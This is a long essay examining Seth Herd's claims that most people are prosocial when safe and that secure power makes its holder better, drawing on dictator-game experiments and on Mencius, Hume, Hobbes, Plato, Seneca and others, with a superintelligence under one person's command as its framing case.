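# Whether most people are prosocial in good circumstances, and whether secure power makes people better

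## The two claims and what would test them

One optimistic view holds that most people wish others well once they are safe and well supplied, and that power nobody can take away makes its holder a better person. The second claim contradicts the common opinion, often expressed by quoting Lord Acton, that power tends to corrupt. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about whether people are kind or selfish by nature and how power changes those who hold it. In the twentieth century, psychologists, economists and political scientists began studying both questions with experiments and statistics.

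In a 2026 debate, Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, defended the optimistic claims that most people are prosocial in good circumstances and that secure power makes people better. He was discussing a person in command of a superintelligence, meaning an AI that is far more capable than people, that does what its controller tells it. Either claim about human character could be true without the other.

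### What Herd claims

The goodwill claim is that most people are "basically good" in good circumstances. Herd calls people basically good if their prosocial motives, those aimed at benefiting others, outweigh their wish to see others harmed. People are in good circumstances when they are physically safe, have material plenty and have no rival they must beat.

This is a very low bar. Suppose a man values a stranger's gain at one thousandth of his own. He will give up a dollar only if strangers gain more than a thousand. He walks past the same beggar every morning, and he would take his neighbour's field if the law allowed it and he had some small use for the land. By this standard he is still basically good, because he gives other people's interests some positive weight. Herd counts even most people whom clinicians class as psychopaths as basically good, since not caring about people is different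 from wanting them to suffer. Herd sets the bar this low because he thinks an all-powerful ruler would give up almost nothing by being kind.

The definition also adds up a person's attitudes toward everyone, so someone who is fond of nearly everybody but wants one small minority driven out of the country can still have a clearly positive total. Herd treats dominance motivation, the wish to rank above others and control them for its own sake, as largely separate, so a basically good ruler might want his subjects to be both happy and submissive.

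A small gift to a stranger supports the goodwill claim about as well as a large one. Spite, a willingness to harm others without material gain and even at a loss to oneself, would count against it. But it would seriously undermine the claim only if it were common, including among people who are safe. Indifference falls on the border between evidence for the claim and evidence against it.

The power claim is that secure power improves the person who holds it. Herd expects someone of average, rather weak goodwill to grow better over the years, and the improvement to eventually outweigh whatever damage the struggle for power did beforehand. He does not expect safety to cure the truly sadistic.

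Whether secure power makes people better depends on the comparison. An unchallenged king may treat his subjects more gently than he would under siege, but still treat people worse than he would have as a private citizen. He may also be gentler in his thirtieth year of rule than in his first. Herd's claim is mainly about change over time, but much of the available evidence concerns the other comparisons.

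### Acting better and becoming better

A man in debt shouts at his children, then stops once he has paid it off. He has become a better person in some lasting way if he keeps his temper through the next year that money is short. If he starts shouting again, his better circumstances had improved his conduct but not his character.

Herd claims that safety improves people's conduct quickly and their character more slowly. The two claims need different tests. A single experiment can show that people act better in comfortable conditions. To show that they have become better, a researcher has to follow the same people for a long time and, ideally, see what they do when the comfort ends.

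It matters whether security makes a ruler better or only lets him act on the goodwill he already has, even if his security is permanent and the bad year never comes. The bar for goodwill is low, so he may start with only a thousandth part. Unless he becomes better, his subjects will depend permanently on that thousandth part, with no hope of more generous treatment.

### Power, secure power and unaccountable power

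Keltner, Anderson and Gruenfeld (2003) define power as a person's relative capacity to change the condition of others by giving or withholding resources, or by punishing them. By this definition, a mother has power over her baby and an examiner has power over a candidate. Money gives its owner power only when somebody depends on getting some of it.

Bettache, Travaglino and Beattie (2025) write in *Redefining power in social psychology* that most social psychologists have defined power in a similar way, as control over outcomes that others value together with freedom from others' influence. They find this definition too narrow because it leaves out the power to decide which questions people discuss and the power to shape what people regard as natural or fair. A ruler who runs the schools and the newspapers has both of these powers. Experimenters, however, have mostly studied control over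 resources.

The standard definition of power also combines freedom from other people with control over them, though a person can have one without the other. A hermit with a private income has freedom but controls nobody, while a factory foreman controls thirty workers and lives in fear of the owner. Herd's optimism rests on the freedom, since a person without rivals has nothing to fear, but most worries about power concern the control. If an experimenter gives someone both, the experiment cannot show which one caused the result.

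Secure power is power that its holder does not expect to lose. Powerful people also report troubles other than the fear of losing power. *Reaching the top but not feeling on top of the world*, a paper on women in positions of power, distinguishes that fear from the feeling of not deserving one's position. Someone whose power is secure is free of the fear but may still feel undeserving.

Unaccountable power, by contrast, is power whose use nobody can punish or correct. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship in which a person must explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them, and may face consequences. *Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not* describes consequences ranging from scornful stares to the loss of liberty or life. By that measure, few people have ever been wholly unaccountable.

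Secure power and unaccountable power can occur separately in everyday life. A university lecturer with a permanent post marks examinations for thirty years. Her power is secure, but it is accountable because a second examiner can change any mark she gives and a student can appeal. A babysitter spends one evening with a child too young to talk. Her power is unaccountable because nobody will find out if she is unkind to him, but it ends at midnight, so it is not secure.

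The distinction matters because it leads to different predictions. If rulers do harm mainly because they fear being overthrown, making them secure should help, whether or not they answer to a court. But if the main cause is that nobody stops them, security will do little good, and it may do harm where it makes them harder to stop. Historical evidence seldom separates these possibilities, because when nobody could remove a ruler, usually nobody could correct them either. The person in Herd's example would also be both secure and unaccountable.

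### Three explanations of a cruel ruler

If a provincial governor begins having petitioners flogged in his fourth year of office, there are at least three possible explanations. Power may have changed him, giving him a wish he didn't have when he arrived. He may always have been someone who would enjoy flogging people, and power revealed this by letting him do it. Or the province may have got a cruel governor because cruel people seek power and win such posts. More than one of these can be true of the same man.

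These explanations have very different consequences for the power claim. If power changed the ruler, the claim depends on which part of holding power changed him. Herd's answer is fear and competition, which security would remove. But security would not remove flattery or the habit of being obeyed, and might increase them. If power revealed the character he already had, security will reveal more of it, and his behavior will depend on that character. The power claim then adds little of its own and depends on the goodwill claim. If cruel people seek power, even a sound finding about most people may not apply to the few who end up ruling.

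Selection, the difference between those who obtain power and everyone else, is the easiest of the three to rule out in an experiment, because the experimenter can assign power by lot so that the powerful and the powerless are alike to begin with. Telling change from revelation is harder, because either would make randomly chosen people behave worse once they have power. The researcher needs to measure people's dispositions beforehand. If only those who were already callous turn harsh, power has revealed their callousness. If gentle people turn harsh too, and stay so for a while after they lose power, it has probably changed them.

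Most people want power, according to *On power and its corrupting effects*, a review of the research, so wanting it doesn't distinguish cruel people from others. For selection to favor cruel people, they would have to want power more than others do or be willing to do more to get it.

### The questions, in order

The two claims break down into six questions, and it helps to take them one at a time.

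1. How do people treat strangers when nothing threatens them? If safe people are often spiteful, both claims are in difficulty at once.
2. What does safety itself change? People who are kind in comfort might have been just as kind in poverty, and then good circumstances deserve none of the credit.
3. What does power add? A safe person with control over others may behave differently from a safe person without it.
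4. Does security remove the harm that power does, if it does any?
5. Who gets power?
6. What do years of security do to a person?

The goodwill claim depends on how people behave when they are safe and on what safety changes. The power claim depends on all the other points as well, and a favourable answer on one does not make up for a bad answer on another. For instance, security might calm every ruler, but the process of gaining power might select mostly people whom no amount of calm would improve.

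### How to read the experiments

Economists and psychologists often measure generosity with the dictator game. An experimenter gives one player, the dictator, $10 to divide with a stranger, who must accept the split. A player who cared only about money would keep all $10. The game is a very small model of secure power because the stranger can neither refuse nor retaliate. When nobody can trace the choice, the game also models unaccountable power.

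In 2011, Christoph Engel published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies of the same question) of the dictator game. *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors* reports its main figures. Across 616 versions of the game, dictators gave away 28.35% of the money on average. Of the roughly 20,000 individual choices Engel could reconstruct, about 64% involved giving something. *Altruism by age and social proximity* cites an older summary by Falk and Fischbacher in which the share of givers was about 80%. The gap is a good reason to prefer large pools of studies to small ones.

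*The effect of conversation on altruism* notes Engel's finding that choices cluster at giving nothing and at an even split, so the average gift is not the typical one. The paper also warns that dictators may give for reasons other than goodwill, such as to do what they guess the experimenter hopes to see or to think well of themselves.

A meta-analyst's choices also matter. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, summarises a 2014 check on Engel's work by Zhang and Ortmann. Most of his results held up, except the one for games in which the dictator may also take money from the stranger. Engel had found that this option made no significant difference, but Zhang and Ortmann rechecked how he had coded it and found that it significantly reduced giving. This matters for the goodwill claim because giving a little when the worst option is to give nothing is weaker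 evidence of goodwill than giving when one could have taken.

Researchers compare studies that use different scales by converting each result into an effect size. The most useful one here is g, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely individuals spread around their average.) Suppose 40 students each have $10 to divide, and half of them have just heard good news. Those 20 give away $3.80 on average, the other 20 give away $2.80, and the standard deviation in each group is $2.50. The $1.00 difference divided by $2.50 is 0.40, and a small correction for sample size brings g to 0.39. If gifts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen student from the good-news group would give more than a randomly chosen student from the other group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

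Now suppose another team repeats the experiment with 400 students and gets a g of 0.10. A simple average of the two results is about 0.25, but a meta-analyst weights each study roughly in proportion to its size and gets about 0.13. Even that may be too high, because researchers are less likely to publish studies that find no effect. g also measures only differences between groups, so it can help show whether power or safety changes people, but not whether their goodwill was above zero to begin with.

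### What each kind of evidence can show

Laboratory studies are best at showing causes, because the experimenter assigns people to conditions at random, but the power these studies give people is tiny. Scheepers, Röell and Ellemers (2015), in *Unstable power threatens the powerful and challenges the powerless*, came unusually close to testing the power claim because they varied security separately from role. They told 80 students at Leiden University that they would design and furnish a house on a computer with a partner. They told some students that they would be chief designer, with the right to instruct and evaluate an assistant, and others that they would be the assistant. The researchers then told half the students that the roles were fixed, and the other half that the roles might change after the first round.

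Chief designers who might lose the role leaned more towards the bodily pattern that psychologists associate with threat, in which the heart pumps relatively little blood and the vessels resist its flow. So insecurity seems to bother people in charge, even when they are in charge of very little. But the assistant did not exist, the session ended before any house was built, and the pay was four euros or course credit. Scheepers and colleagues measured the designers' strain but did not test whether it would lead them to treat a real assistant worse, and the power claim depends on that.

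Bettache and colleagues object more broadly that such studies rely on brief, artificial situations and mostly on Western students. They also point to two problems that bear directly on the power claim. Experimenters find it hard to make people feel powerful without also putting them in a good mood, which may itself affect generosity. Experimenters also usually create the experience of gaining power, so results from someone who became chief designer ten minutes ago may not apply to someone who has ruled for thirty years.

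Field studies follow people in their ordinary lives, where the money and authority are real and last longer. But people who gain money or authority usually differ from others beforehand. If managers are harsher than other employees, for example, the job may have changed them or they may have been harsh already. Researchers therefore look for cases where chance decided who gained money or authority, such as a lottery win. Those cases are few, and the power in them is still modest.

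The only evidence on people who held power over millions for decades is historical. There were few such rulers, they were not randomly assigned to power, and much of what we know about them comes from courtiers or enemies. Herd himself points out that none of them was secure in his sense, because every ruler so far has depended on soldiers and other people's labour, and has had to expect to grow old and die.

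Nobody has observed the degree of power that the claim is about, so any conclusion about it has to extrapolate beyond the evidence. Scientists often do this when a pattern is steady, but it is riskier here because Herd expects the pattern to reverse. He thinks power made people worse while they had to fight for it and will make them better once they no longer have to. Since he expects past rulers to have behaved badly, the long record of bad rulers does not refute him.

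But security comes in degrees. A judge appointed for life has more of it than one who faces re-election, and a king with a settled succession has more than a usurper. If security improves people, some of the improvement should appear in comparisons like these, provided the researcher can hold accountability constant. If the improvement begins only when security is complete, no evidence now available could test the claim.

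## What philosophers have said about goodness, safety and power

Nobody has observed completely secure power, but philosophers have imagined it many times. They have also imagined a world with more than enough for everyone, a people too weak to resist, and a ring that makes its wearer invisible. Such thought experiments can reveal which motives a writer blames for bad behaviour, though they cannot show how people would really behave. One can then ask whether safety and plenty would remove those motives.

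### Mencius and Xunzi on hunger and goodness

The Chinese philosopher Mencius held something close to the goodwill claim. He lived from roughly 380 to 300 BCE, a time of constant war between the Chinese states, according to Eno's (2016) translation of *Mencius*, the book that Mencius's followers compiled.

Mencius asks his readers to imagine someone who suddenly sees a small child about to fall into a well. He argues that anyone would feel alarm, and not because they wanted the parents' friendship or the neighbours' praise, or disliked the sound of screaming. The suddenness matters because it leaves the onlooker no time to work out what he might gain. As Eno points out in a note, Mencius claims only that everyone would feel alarm, so someone might feel it and still not try to save the child.

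That jolt is enough to meet Herd's low bar, at least towards the child. But it gives little evidence of the man's attitude to a family across the river he has quarrelled with for years, and Herd's definition depends on the sum of the man's attitudes to everyone.

Mencius calls the feeling a seed and thinks its growth depends heavily on circumstances. He says that most young men behave well in years of good harvest and turn vicious when the harvest fails, although their nature at birth is the same. He compares them to barley, which grows unevenly when the soil and rain are uneven.

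Mencius also compares people to Ox Mountain, a bare hill outside the capital of Qi. Trees covered it until people from the city cut them down. New shoots kept coming up after rain, but cattle and sheep ate them, and eventually visitors assumed that nothing had ever grown there. Mencius says a man's better feelings also recover a little overnight, but his actions the next day destroy them again. If this goes on long enough, a night's rest no longer repairs the damage, and other people conclude that he never had any good in him.

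Herd's hope that weak goodwill will grow over years of security is similar to Mencius's idea that goodness grows from shoots. But Mencius blames damage to the shoots on a person's own daily actions, so safety from enemies would let them grow only if fear of enemies was what made that person behave badly.

In his fullest discussion of livelihood, Mencius tells King Xuan of Qi that ordinary people cannot keep a steady heart without a steady living. Only a gentleman, meaning a man of education and trained character, can do so. Mencius says that a ruler who lets people sink into crime and then punishes them has set a trap for them. So he wants the king to make sure that every family has mulberry trees for silk, pigs and chickens, and enough time to work its fields, and then to provide schooling. Mencius thinks that well-fed people are easy to lead towards goodness, but he does not claim that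 food makes them good.

The king is a difficult case for anyone who believes that plenty makes people kind. He once saw an ox on its way to slaughter and spared it because he could not bear its whimpering. He told his servants to use a sheep instead, which he had not seen. Mencius takes the story as proof that the king has enough compassion to rule well, and asks why none of it reaches his subjects. The king already has fine food, clothes, music and attendants. Mencius guesses that he wants more territory and homage from the rulers of Qin and Chu, and the king does not deny it. Qi later invaded the neighbouring state of Yan, as Eno recounts, and Mencius resigned his post in Qi in despair.

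King Xuan had powerful neighbours, so he was not secure in Herd's sense, and he might have been gentler without them. But besides protection from them, he wanted them to bow to him.

Elsewhere Mencius doubts that comfort is good for people. He says that even a beggar will refuse a bowl of rice that someone has trampled on, but people will accept a huge official salary without asking whether it is right, because they want a beautiful house and the gratitude of hangers-on. A perfectly secure ruler could also easily lack both critics and enemies, and Mencius says that a state with no critics at home and no enemies abroad will usually perish.

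Xunzi, a later philosopher in the same Confucian tradition, took the opposite view of human nature. In *The Nature of Man is Evil*, he writes that people are born envious and eager for gain, and become good only through training, just as crooked wood must be steamed and bent to become straight. His evidence is that good manners go against what people feel, as when a hungry man lets his elders eat first. He also says that if the ruler, the laws and all punishments disappeared, the strong would immediately rob the weak.

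Mencius and Xunzi disagree less than they seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that both thought everyone could become good, and that Xunzi used the word "nature" for what people have from birth, before they reflect on it or restrain it, which is not what Mencius meant. They differ mainly over how much people need teachers and laws to become good.

Xunzi's thought experiment removes accountability and safety together. Without laws, no one punishes the strong, but they also have to fear one another, so the robbery he predicts might come from fear. His remark about envy is a bigger problem for the goodwill claim, because a farmer with a full barn can still resent his neighbour's good harvest.

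### Hume on plenty and on the helpless

In *Of Justice*, a section of his second *Enquiry* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume explains why people have rules of property by imagining a world where nature gives everyone all they could want without work. People there would spend their time on music, conversation and friendship. Nobody would invent property, because anyone who lost something could easily take another just as good. Hume concludes that justice would be useless in such a world, but every other social virtue would increase tenfold.

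This is a very strong version of the goodwill claim, and Hume offers no argument for it beyond calling it evident. He is more careful about the opposite extreme. He thinks that after a shipwreck, or in a besieged city where people are starving, self-preservation rightly overrides the ordinary rules of property. Real societies lie between these extremes, with limited goods and people who favour themselves and their friends.

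Hume's example of plenty removes quarrels over things, but it does not obviously remove quarrels over insults or who is in charge. Hume notes that poets who described a golden age imagined people without ambition or cruelty, as well as rivers of milk. They did not expect plenty alone to prevent conflict.

Later in the same section, Hume imagines a case very close to secure and unaccountable power. People live among creatures who can reason but are so weak that they can never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. The creatures must immediately hand over whatever people want. Hume says people would still have a duty of humanity to treat the creatures gently, but justice would not apply, and human kindness would be the creatures' only protection.

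Hume sets justice aside in both cases because it would be of no use, but the results are very different. Nobody in the land of plenty needs protection, while the weak creatures need it badly and lack it only because the strong have nothing to gain from justice. Someone who reads only the first case might conclude that secure people can safely do without rules.

Hume writes that Europeans thought they stood in this position towards the native peoples they called Indians, and threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". The colonists did not have perfect plenty or perfect safety, and many had come to get rich, so the example does not refute Herd. But on Hume's account, the Europeans' belief in their own great superiority led them to abandon the humanity that was supposed to remain when justice no longer applied.

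### Which of Hobbes's causes of quarrel safety removes

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes listed three motives that are useful for testing Herd's claims. In *Leviathan* (1651), he wrote that people quarrel mainly because of competition, which leads them to attack for gain, distrust (which he called "diffidence"), which leads them to attack for safety, and glory, which leads them to attack for reputation.

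Safety removes distrust as a reason to attack others, almost by definition. In Hobbes's example, a man who plants a good field and builds a house on it can expect others to band together to take it from him and perhaps kill him. Whoever takes it is then in the same danger. Even someone who only wants to keep his farm therefore has a reason to strike first and bring his neighbours under his control. He would not have this reason if nobody could ever take the farm. Much of Herd's explanation of why power has made people worse is about insecurity of this kind.

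Plenty removes much competition, but not all of it. Hobbes says that people who want the same thing are mostly trying to stay alive, but sometimes only want pleasure. A rich society can give everyone a warm house, but people may still compete for the only house on the hill. It also cannot supply what some of Hobbes's attackers want, which is to be masters of other people. In the same chapter, he says that some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their security requires. He thinks only some people are like this, but that they force everyone else to arm.

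People who are safe and have plenty can still fight for glory. Hobbes writes that everyone wants his companions to value him as highly as he values himself, and that when they show contempt, he tries to force more respect out of them by hurting them. Even a word, a smile or a difference of opinion can start such a fight.

Hobbes adds that a man will go after those who slight him "as far as he dares", so fear limits the violence people commit for glory. Security removes the other two motives for violence, at least in large part, but it also removes the main restraint on this one. Whether a secure person would behave better overall depends on how much of the harm people do comes from fear and want and how much from pride. Hobbes does not say, and the answer cannot be inferred from his argument.

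One could reply that a secure ruler receives enough respect to satisfy his pride. This may be true of some people, but Hobbes's proud man wants others to share his opinion of himself, and a forced bow is poor evidence that they do. His opinion of himself may also rise as people bow more deeply, so that he wants still more respect.

Pride can also do good, since a ruler who wants admiration may build hospitals to get it. Hobbes did not expect absolute rulers to be cruel, because he thought a king's strength and glory lay in the vigour of his subjects. This argument holds only if the king needs vigorous subjects.

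Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that Hobbes had mistaken a product of society for human nature. In his *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* (1755), he distinguished *amour de soi*, the wish to look after oneself, from *amour-propre*, the wish to stand higher than others in their eyes and one's own. He believed that people were born with *amour de soi* and with pity for anything that suffers. In his account, *amour-propre* began when families who had settled in huts gathered in their free time to sing and dance. Each person began to look at the others and to want to be looked at. The best dancers and the most handsome people got the most attention, which led them to vanity and contempt and the rest to shame and envy.

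Rousseau gives little support to the idea that plenty brings out the best in people, though he is usually counted as an optimist about human nature. His villagers start ranking one another after they have homes and leisure. He also says that the rich and powerful value what they have only because others lack it, and would stop being happy if the people stopped being miserable. If he is right, the rich and powerful gain from other people's suffering even when they need nothing from them, which is close to the spite that would count against Herd.

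Rousseau admits that his history is guesswork, and he gives no data to support his accusation against the rich. Still, although he and Hobbes disagreed about almost everything else in human nature, neither expected the wish to rank above others to fade once people were comfortable.

### Rulers who do harm because they are afraid

Xenophon, an Athenian soldier and writer of the fourth century BCE, made the best ancient case that insecurity makes rulers bad. In his dialogue *Hiero*, the poet Simonides visits Hiero, the tyrant of Syracuse, and supposes that tyrants enjoy life more than other people. Hiero replies that he cannot enjoy anything, because he suspects his food, his friends and his family. He fears brave men because they might risk something for freedom, clever men because they might plot, and just men because the people might prefer them as rulers. So he gets rid of them and has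 to rely on the unjust and the servile. He cannot give up power, because he could never repay everyone he has robbed or make up for those he has killed.

Hiero explains his conduct almost entirely by fear. He recognises good men, and says he destroys them because they are dangerous to him. But he is a tyrant explaining his own crimes to a guest, so he has an obvious motive for presenting them as forced on him.

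Simonides tells Hiero to hand out prizes in person and leave punishments to others, to use his foreign guards to protect the citizens as well as himself, and to spend his own money on the city. The people will then love him, and their love will keep him safe. Herd expects the reverse, that security will produce good conduct. If Hiero were already perfectly safe, he would lose his main reason to follow Simonides' advice.

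Hiero complains that honours from frightened people are not really honours, and that he cannot tell whether anyone who embraces him means it. Even a safe tyrant would therefore have one reason left to treat people well. He might want them to love him freely and find that they won't unless he treats them well, though he might also decide that obedience is good enough.

The Roman philosopher Seneca made similar arguments to a real ruler in *On Mercy*, which he wrote in about 55 CE for the emperor Nero, his eighteen-year-old former pupil. He tells Nero that a cruel ruler makes enemies, has to kill them in self-defence, and makes more enemies by killing them, while a merciful ruler hardly needs guards. He tells a story about the emperor Augustus, who discovered that a man named Cinna was plotting to kill him. Augustus pardoned Cinna on the advice of his wife, Livia, and later made him consul.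 In Seneca's telling, nobody plotted against Augustus again.

Augustus is a good example for Herd's story of improvement. As a young man fighting for power, he had hundreds of his opponents killed, and after beating all his rivals, he became known for mildness. But Seneca refuses to call this mercy. He says Augustus's cruelty had merely worn itself out, and contrasts him with Nero, whom he praises for having shed no blood. An old man may stop killing because he is tired, because his enemies are dead or because he has come to care about people. His subjects would find it hard to tell which, and only the last would be the change of character that Herd expects.

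Seneca blames fear for keeping a cruel ruler cruel, but not fear alone, since he describes some tyrants as taking pleasure in killing. He wrote the book to persuade Nero, whom no court could try, and never suggests that anyone could make him behave. Ancient historians report that Nero had his stepbrother Britannicus poisoned at about the time Seneca was writing, and had his mother killed four years later. Nero had some reason to fear both of them, so we can't tell from these crimes whether insecurity or impunity was to blame.

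### Rulers who do harm because nobody can stop them

In the second book of the *Republic*, Plato has Glaucon, a companion of Socrates, tell a story about impunity alone. A shepherd in Lydia finds a gold ring in a chasm opened by an earthquake. (The ring is usually called the ring of Gyges, although Glaucon says the shepherd was an ancestor of Gyges.) The shepherd becomes invisible when he turns the ring's stone inwards. He gets himself sent to the palace, seduces the queen, and with her help kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon says that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, both would end up stealing and killing.

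The shepherd in Glaucon's story commits his crimes because nobody will catch him, not because he fears the king or is defending himself. The ring gives him unaccountable power but no office that anyone could take away, whereas real rulers usually have both. Glaucon offers no evidence for his prediction, though anonymous versions of the dictator game now test it on a very small scale. He does not believe it himself, but puts the common view as forcefully as he can so that Socrates will answer it.

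Socrates' answer takes up most of the *Republic* and includes a portrait of the tyrant in the ninth book. Everyone has lawless desires, he says, which come out in dreams when reason is asleep. In a few people, law and reason have almost got rid of them. A tyrannical man does while awake what others only dream of. He is like this before he gains power, and ruling makes him more envious, faithless and unjust. Plato therefore thinks that the wrong kind of person rises to power, that power lets him act on desires he already had, and that it also makes him worse.

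Socrates also describes the tyrant's fear, comparing him to a rich man with fifty slaves. In the city the rich man is not afraid of them, because every other citizen would come to his aid. If a god carried him, his family and his slaves off to a desert, he would be terrified, and would start flattering his slaves and promising them their freedom. The tyrant always lives like this. But his desires came before his fear, and they would remain if he were safe. Plato would expect a safe tyrant to be less anxious, and perhaps to kill fewer people who threatened him, without becoming a good man.

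Lord Acton blamed impunity even more directly. His famous sentence, that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely, comes from a letter he wrote in 1887 to Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman and historian. Acton, a Catholic, thought Creighton's history of the papacy was far too gentle with popes who permitted persecution. Creighton thought historians should make allowances for people in authority. Acton replied that if historians presume anything about popes and kings, they should presume the worst, and more so as the power increases. He argued that historians had to hold such people responsible after their deaths because no court could do so in their lifetimes.

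He was therefore arguing about how to judge the dead, and offered his sentence as a rule for weighing evidence. He did not explain in the letter how power corrupts. He added that great men are almost always bad men, even when they have influence without authority. That might mean that influence corrupts too, or that bad men are more likely to become great.

Immanuel Kant worried more about rulers' judgment than their motives. In a supplement he added to *Perpetual Peace* in 1796, he rejected Plato's proposal that philosophers should be kings, writing that having power inevitably spoils the free judgment of reason. He wanted rulers to let philosophers speak in public and to listen to what they say.

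A ruler can do this kind of harm without ill will. A king who wants his people to eat may order them to plant the wrong crop, and hear from everyone around him that the harvest is excellent. Mencius described how this happens. In Eno's translation, when a minister offers advice and the ruler looks as if he already knows it, honest people keep a thousand *li* (several hundred kilometres) away and flatterers come instead. Mencius also compared his rare meetings with a king to one day of sunshine for a plant that then spends ten days in the frost. Criticism does not threaten a secure ruler, so he can safely listen to it, but he can also safely ignore it, and Kant's remedy works only if he listens.

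Hume is among those who blame impunity, since in his example the weak suffer because they cannot make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. Of these writers, only Xenophon gives an explanation that would lead us to expect security alone to improve people greatly.

### Whether kindness that depends on ease is good character

Many philosophers would hesitate to call people good if they are kind only when they are safe and comfortable. In the Aristotelian tradition, a virtue such as generosity is a settled disposition to act well for the right reasons, and it shows most clearly when acting well is hard. Mencius made the same distinction when he said that only a gentleman keeps a steady heart without a steady living.

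In the late 1990s, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris argued that hardly anyone has virtues of this kind. Their position, called situationism, relies on experiments in which small changes in circumstances made a large difference to how people behaved. In 1973, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 seminary students to another building to give a talk, which for some of them was about the Good Samaritan. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing. Some help was offered by 63% of those who had time to spare, compared with 10% of those who had been told they were late.

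Doris also emphasized a 1972 study by Alice Isen and Paula Levin. They left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones and had a woman drop a folder of papers in front of each person who left the booth. Of the 16 people who had found a dime, 14 helped her, compared with 1 of the 25 who had not. Two other teams repeated the study in the 1970s and found no such effect. The seminary study was small too, but being in a hurry is a more believable reason for walking past someone than not having found a dime.

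Harman concluded that there may be no character traits in the ordinary sense. Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), allowed that people have narrow traits, so someone might be reliably honest in examinations but reliably dishonest about his taxes. He advised people to choose their situations carefully. For example, he thought that someone whose spouse is away would be wiser to decline a dinner invitation from a colleague they have been flirting with than to go and trust their character.

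Situationism supports Herd less than it first seems to. If circumstances govern conduct, good circumstances should produce good conduct. But the circumstances in these experiments were trivial, and they affected people who were already safe and fed. If running late can keep a comfortable seminary student from helping a stranger in distress, safety and plenty do not guarantee kindness on a given occasion. A ruler also arranges his own situations, and may not avoid the ones that tempt him to act badly.

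Some defenders of virtue ethics reply that virtue was always supposed to be rare, so the experiments' results would not have surprised Aristotle. Gopal Sreenivasan argued in 2002 that psychologists had decided which acts counted as honest or kind, and that their subjects might reasonably have disagreed. Rachana Kamtekar argued in 2004 that the ancient philosophers understood character as how a person reasons about everything that matters to them, which one act cannot reveal. For example, a late student who hurries past someone in need may be thinking of the people waiting for him.

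These replies defend the idea of virtue, but they do not show that it is common, and one of them is that most people lack it. This barely weakens Herd's claim. His "basically good" person needs only a slight surplus of goodwill, and someone who helps strangers when he has time to spare may well have one.

In *Moral Character* (2013) and later books, the philosopher Christian Miller argues that most people have what he calls mixed traits rather than virtues or vices. A mixed trait is stable, so a person tends to respond in the same way whenever the same circumstances return. It includes dispositions to help people and to harm or ignore them, and different things trigger each. Guilt, a good mood or the wish to avoid embarrassment may lead a person to help. Fear of looking foolish may stop him, and an insult may make him cruel.

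Security would remove some of the triggers Miller describes, both of neglect and of kindness. A secure ruler has less to fear and is seldom in a hurry, so fear and haste would less often lead him to neglect others. But people often help because others are watching, or because they would be ashamed to face someone they had let down, and a ruler who never has to face anyone may feel little pressure from either. He would also be insulted less often, though he would be freer to punish insults.

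### Whether a forecast needs only conduct

A defender of the optimistic view might say that if we only want to know how a person will treat others, it doesn't matter whether he deserves to be called virtuous. If a man is gentle with his servants whenever he has slept well, and he will sleep well for the rest of his life, his servants have no reason to worry about his character.

For most purposes, kindness in comfortable circumstances counts, and this is a fair reply to a philosopher who says it does not. A child pulled out of a well is just as safe if her rescuer was in a good mood. The claim that most people are prosocial in good circumstances requires only that their good conduct last as long as those circumstances do.

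The reply is weaker as a defence of the power claim, because predicting how people will use power requires knowing which circumstances their kindness depends on. Comfortable people who treat others well are usually also people whom others can criticise, refuse or take to court. Their kindness should survive absolute power if it depends only on comfort, but it may not if it depends partly on having to answer to others. When people have always had both comfort and accountability, their past conduct is not enough to settle which explanation is right. Settling it also requires asking about their motives and character.

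How often a person behaves badly also matters. Suppose a man treats people decently on 999 occasions out of 1,000, and makes ten decisions a day that affect someone else. He will behave badly about once every hundred days, or about 110 times in thirty years. His friends would rightly call him a good man, since most of his lapses would be sharp words he could apologise for the next morning. The same record would be much worse if each decision affected a province and nobody could reverse it. A person of firm character and a person who is usually in a good mood may be hard to tell apart on an ordinary day, but they would differ in those 110 cases.

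Herd's claim about improvement necessarily involves character, because it predicts that the ruler will come to care more about others. A ruler who is mild only because he has run out of people to fight, like Seneca's Augustus, would not be evidence for it.

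## How people treat strangers when nothing threatens them

Herd's goodwill claim is about how much people care about others compared with themselves. Let *a* be the weight a person gives to someone else's gain, if an equal gain of his own has a weight of 1. Someone with an *a* of 1 cares about a stranger as much as himself. At 0 he doesn't care about the stranger at all, and below 0 he wants the stranger to lose. If *b* is the other person's gain and *c* is what the helper loses by helping, someone who acts only on this weight will help when *a* × *b* is greater than *c*.

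People also act from habit, embarrassment and principle, so nobody follows this rule exactly. But it helps us judge how much goodwill a person would need to give money away in an experiment. In the dictator game, the stranger gains one dollar for every dollar the dictator gives up, so by this rule the dictator should give only if his *a* is greater than 1. Hardly anyone cares that much about a person they will never meet. Dictators who give nothing may therefore still be basically good by Herd's standard, and those who give probably have some reason besides goodwill.

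### Gifts to strangers in the laboratory

Most dictators in the studies Engel pooled gave something. About one in six split the money evenly, and about one in twenty gave all of it away. Researchers later ran experiments to find out why.

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) put University of Maryland students in pairs of strangers and gave each student $5. One student in each pair, called the dictator, got another $5 to keep or share. Of these dictators, 71% gave something. Among other dictators, who could also take $1 from the stranger, only 35% gave anything. When dictators could take up to $5, 10% gave, and at least half took $4.50 or more.

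The option to take money should not matter to someone who gives because he wants the stranger to have more, since a student who wanted to hand over $2 could still do it. List thinks people work out from the available choices what others expect of them. Giving nothing looks mean when it is the worst a dictator can do, but fairly decent when he could have taken all the stranger's money.

In List's last version, both students first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour. The dictators could again take up to $5, but 66% neither gave nor took. Another 28% took something and 6% gave. Taking $5 costs the other person $5, so under the rule, anyone with an *a* below 1 would take it. Most took nothing, probably because they thought the other student had earned the money.

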